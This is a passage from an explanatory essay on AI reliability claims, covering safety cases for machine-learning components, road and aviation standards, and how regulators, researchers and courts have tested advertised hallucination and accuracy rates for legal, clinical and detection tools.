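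The evidence seems weakest at stage 2. Mean average precision combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit, averaged over the test images. A car at 30 miles an hour takes about six seconds to cover 80 metres, during which a camera might take 180 frames. If a detector misses nine scattered frames of every sign, the car will still stop every time. A second detector might detect 19 signs in every frame and never detect the twentieth. Both find signs in 95% of frames, and both could score above 0.90. The stage 1 requirement, read strictly, rules out the second detector because it applies to *any* stop sign, but the average score does not rule it out. The Mars Polar Lander's engineers lost a requirement in much the same way.

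Paterson and colleagues say developers must justify this step, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. A direct fix would be to count signs missed for too long as well as frames.

The stage 5 tests deliberately include many difficult images, so their pass rate doesn't show how often the system will fail on the road. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) try to estimate the failure rate in use in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They estimate how likely a classifier is to be wrong in small regions of its input space, and weight the results by how often inputs from each region occur in use (the operational profile). The case can then claim a probability of misclassification per random input, provided the operational profile is right.

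Monitoring a system in use can force engineers to revisit the whole argument. Engineers who applied AMLAS to a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer learned during deployment that it could identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Their analysis had not listed this hazard, so they went back to stage 1. AMLAS was developed mainly for components like this one, which learn from labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues say large language models are not their main concern.

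### Doubts about assurance cases

The most serious objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson has raised this objection and argues that analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe. Critics often cite the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe and missed the dangers that led to the fire.

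Supporters reply that the bias exists with or without a written argument. A certificate that developers followed a process can hide the same assumption, while an explicit argument lets outsiders challenge it. The National Research Council wanted cases clear enough that reviewing one costs at most a tenth as much as writing it. Some methods also require writers to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* collected its list in dedicated workshops. For the stop-sign case, an obvious defeater would be "the missed frames may all belong to the same signs".

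This is a good reply, but it relies on somebody having the time, independence and incentive to attack the argument. If the developers write the list of defeaters, it may omit the same things as the argument.

Another doubt is whether AMLAS makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues cite its use on a sepsis treatment adviser, an emergency braking system and a wildfire alarm. These examples show that engineers can apply the method and find it helpful, but not that systems with an AMLAS safety case have fewer accidents, which would be much harder to establish. Templates also add a risk, because an argument that suited one system can be dangerous when copied to another.

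### The standards in late 2026

The main documents for road vehicles cover different levels of the system. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components inside a vehicle, including their requirements, their data and the argument that they are safe enough. It supplements the existing car standards on malfunctions (ISO 26262) and on designs that are inadequate even when nothing malfunctions (ISO 21448). UL 4600 covers the complete autonomous vehicle. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but leaves the choice of technology and the acceptable level of risk largely to the developer. A stop-sign detector's safety case could therefore follow ISO/PAS 8800 and form one part of a larger case under UL 4600.

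| Document | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Published December 2024, as a specification that ranks below a full ISO standard |
| UL 4600 | Whole autonomous vehicles | Published 2020; third edition 2023 |
| EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Second issue 2024; more specific requirements in preparation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Aircraft and ground equipment that use machine learning | Draft in December 2026 |

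Aviation's written standards are further behind. The main software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace every requirement to code, which they can't do for trained weights. A joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked on the problem since 2019, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would need. The committee opened a draft to public comment in August 2025, as EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced. Slides from SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114 (2025) that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. Supporting reports, including one on gaps in the standard's treatment of reinforcement learning, are due in June 2027.

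EASA's existing guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the regulator is moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation. Until the joint standard appears, a company that wants to certify a learned runway detector has no finished industry standard to follow in developing it, and will have to work out with the regulator what evidence is enough.

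## Public claims of error-free AI

A safety case can take many pages to set out the scope of its claims, but an advertisement usually makes its claim in a number or a phrase. Companies have advertised AI products as "hallucination-free", 98% accurate, or making a severe error less than once in 100,000 times. Researchers and regulators have examined some of these claims and shown what each one covered.

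### "Hallucination-free" legal citations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate the American market for legal research, both released AI research tools in late 2023 and early 2024. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes an answer from them.

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reprints the companies' claims. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, wrote that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts".

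Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of the tools with 202 questions: 80 were general legal questions, 70 depended on a particular place or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not pick the ones the tools had failed. They graded every answer by hand. A second grader, who had not seen the first grades, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with 85% of the first grades.

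An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and uncited correct statements counted as incomplete. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
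| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | just over 17% | about half |

The often-quoted hallucination rates of 17% to 33% are shares of all questions, including those a tool declined to answer. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI had about the same rate as Lexis+ AI only because it gave so few complete answers.

LexisNexis's claim and the study's finding can both be true. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by a different judge, so the answer was wrong even though the citation was genuine. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could answer every question by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case, and still satisfy the claim. The claim covered only the lookup of citations, which ordinary software can check, and not how the model used the cases it found.

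The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, so they could also suggest which layer had failed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, and faulty reasoning to 28%. For the Westlaw tool, the figures were 20% and 61%. Lexis+ AI would therefore probably benefit more from better search, and the Westlaw tool from a better model.

#### What the vendors disputed

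The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not include the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a library of practical guides, was the wrong product to test on case law. The objection was fair, but LawNext (2024), a legal technology news site, reported that the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers put the same questions to the tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

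One reason may be answer length, according to a second LawNext (2024) report. The Westlaw tool's answers had more room for mistakes because they averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350-word answers with the same error rate per word, its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to roughly 26%. Length could then explain about half of the gap between the two tools.

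LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, objected that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than the company did. He said users can tell from a missing link that LexisNexis could not validate the citation. That is useful, but a lawyer also needs the cited case to support the argument. Thomson Reuters now seems to agree. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026), the company's head of reliability for CoCounsel, writes that citing a real case for something it does not support can be more dangerous than inventing one, because an invented case is easier to catch.

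Thomson Reuters also said that its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to a post republished by Practice Source. This figure and the study's 42% could both be correct. If a tenth of customers' questions were as hard as the study's, and the tool answered 95% of the others correctly, it would be about 90% accurate overall. Magesh and colleagues accept that their figures do not estimate the error rate in ordinary use, since only the vendors know what customers ask. But the vendors did not publish their internal data, so outsiders could not check the 90%.

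Critics, like vendors, can misstate what a figure measures. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) summarises the study as finding "fabricated citations" in 17% to 33% of responses, although many of the errors involved real cases that the tools had misread. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". The figure is an AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, which leaves out the questions the model answered correctly. Voss places the model among those that answered at least 45% correctly, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 2.3% of all questions.

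#### Tests since 2024

The study's figures are for software from the spring of 2024, which both companies have since replaced. No independent retest of the same products seems to have appeared. LawNext (2025) reports that, in a benchmark by the testing company Vals AI, three other legal tools and ChatGPT scored 79% to 81% for accuracy on 210 questions, compared with 71% for lawyers. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part.

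In August 2026 Thomson Reuters published its own results, in which lawyers reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks and preferred it to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them. This is decent evidence that the product is useful, but it is not an error rate, because a memo can be better than the reference answer and still misquote a case.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, built eight systems and tested them on European data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8% to 48%. The error rate a vendor could truthfully advertise depends on whether it counts claims or answers. On data protection law, one system, which used GPT-5, hallucinated only 1.5% of its individual claims, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one hallucinated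 claim, because an average answer made about 18 claims.

### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company, saying that an investigation had found these figures "likely inaccurate".

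A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the evidence came from a random selection of summaries. A second AI model flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviewed the flagged ones.

By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 summaries without a severe hallucination. A sample of that size was possible, since the company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The second model is a weaker point, because if it missed nine in ten severe hallucinations, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would look like 1 in 100,000. To measure its miss rate, physicians would have to read many summaries that it had not flagged.

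Pieces also defined the "severe" category itself. It said that the industry had no standard way to classify such errors and that its own system had taken several years to build. The company denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate, and the settlement did not establish who was right.

The settlement did not include a fine. Rangel (2024), in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*, lists its terms, which run until 2029. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how it was calculated. It must also warn customers about known or reasonably knowable harms. Fox, in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, reports that the company may use an independent auditor instead of disclosure.

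This remedy suits the problem, because a hospital can't judge a "severe hallucination rate" without knowing what counts as severe and who checked for it. The remedy doesn't require the method to be good, so the hospital still needs someone who can evaluate it.

### Accuracy claims and the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising anywhere in the economy, and it has done so over several claims about AI. The companies below settled, so no court tested the allegations.

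| Company and product | Claim | What the FTC alleged | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, legal chatbot | A "robot lawyer" that could replace human ones | The company had not tested whether its output matched a lawyer's | $193,000, and a notice to past subscribers |
| IntelliVision, facial recognition | Zero gender or racial bias | The company lacked the evidence | No such claims without competent testing |
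| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98% accurate | 53% accurate on general text | No accuracy claims without reliable evidence |

Workado's accuracy claim did not hold for the detector's full range of uses. According to the FTC, the company said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but had trained the model only to classify academic writing. Even if the 98% accuracy figure had been right for student essays, it would not have shown how well the detector worked on blog posts. An accuracy of 53% would be barely better than guessing on a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts.

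In its final order of August 2025, the FTC required Workado to keep the evidence behind any future accuracy claim and to email eligible customers about the settlement.

Under American law, a company must also have its evidence when it makes the claim. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) alleges that Workado could not substantiate its claim when it made it. A successful test a year later would not have met this requirement. The standard for sufficient evidence is less settled. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects such evidence to include information about how the developer trained and tested the model.

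### Rules that require a stated accuracy

Advertising law applies only once a company has made a claim. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make one about accuracy if it classes their system as high-risk, as it does for some systems used in hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 15, these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics behind it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected accuracy. Together, the two articles come close to requiring a written statement of the conditions under which the accuracy claim holds, although the Act sets no minimum score.

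The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that helps a court research and interpret the law, but not the same kind of tool in a law firm. A vendor could therefore be required to give courts an accuracy figure that it doesn't have to give law firms.

These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone relying on a date should check whether the delay is in force for the product concerned.

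Medical regulators ask for evidence before a product goes on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a device for a stated intended use, so approval to detect one disease does not cover another. Under its rule for software that diagnoses eye disease from photographs of the retina, the maker must supply clinical data and summarise the results in the labelling. The data must include sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the software catches, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A single accuracy figure could hide a very low sensitivity if few patients have the disease.

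The FDA also lets makers submit a plan for later changes to an AI device, including the tests each change must pass. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can release the software updates it covers without a new application. This addresses a weakness of most advertised figures, which are given without a software version or date.

### Courts and normally running systems

People harmed by a wrong answer usually can't show which layer produced it, and so far courts have not required them to. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument and found negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. On this reasoning, an airline with good test records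 might have had a defence.

A German court took a different approach after Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results, wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams. On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court granted an interim injunction and held Google directly liable (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). German courts had given search engines some protection for displaying what other people wrote. The Munich court refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews because Google's system composes new text rather than listing other people's pages.

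The judges also thought that Google could have caught the error. PPC Land quotes them as saying in the judgment that the company could check an overview against its sources without contacting their authors. The publishers had complained in February, by lawyer's letter, email and online form.

Security Management reports that Google said it would appeal and told reporters that the "overwhelming majority" of overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but it is an average over everyone's searches. This kind of failure is likely to recur whenever somebody searches for the same company and the word "scam", so the publisher's own customers could see a very high error rate even if the overall rate is very low.

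The ruling is an interim decision by a lower court, and the Canadian one came from a small-claims tribunal, so neither binds many other judges. But both the court and the tribunal rejected the argument that people could have checked the answer for themselves. Google repeated that argument after losing, according to The Decoder (2026).

### When a disclaimer is fair

Every honest reliability claim has exclusions, so a disclaimer can be a proper part of one. The runway detector's exclusion of night landings is fair because a pilot can tell whether it is dark, and the detector is still useful by day. LexisNexis's warning about unlinked citations is similar because it identifies which citations need extra care.

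A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help a lawyer find the wrong answers. If 17 answers in 100 are wrong and all 100 carry the same notice, the lawyer has to check all 100. The lawyers in the Vals benchmark took about 23 minutes per question. An AI tool still saves time if opening and reading the sources behind an answer takes ten minutes, but if it takes 25, the tool no longer saves the time it was bought to save.

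How much checking can fairly be expected also depends on who is asked to do it. In April 2026 a US appeals court, in *U.S. v. Farris*, criticised a lawyer whose brief, prepared with CoCounsel, contained "false quotations and misleading legal arguments". LLRX quotes the court's view that citing real cases did not excuse him, since lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they file. That seems right for someone with a legal education and access to the database, but it would be unreasonable to expect as much from a bereaved passenger reading an airline's own website.

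The vendor still arguably shares responsibility with the lawyer. Advertising citations as "100% hallucination-free" encourages customers to check less, and the vendor gains from that impression even if the claim is literally true because it covers only "linked" citations. A fair version would say, in the same place, that every linked citation leads to a real document but that the document may not support the answer.

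That claim would sound less impressive, but a customer could test it. Customers have no way to test some newer slogans, such as "Fiduciary-Grade AI", which Thomson Reuters now uses to advertise CoCounsel. The term refers to the legal duty to put a client's interests first. The slogan doesn't specify what counts as a failure or how often failures occur, so no number of wrong answers could prove it false.
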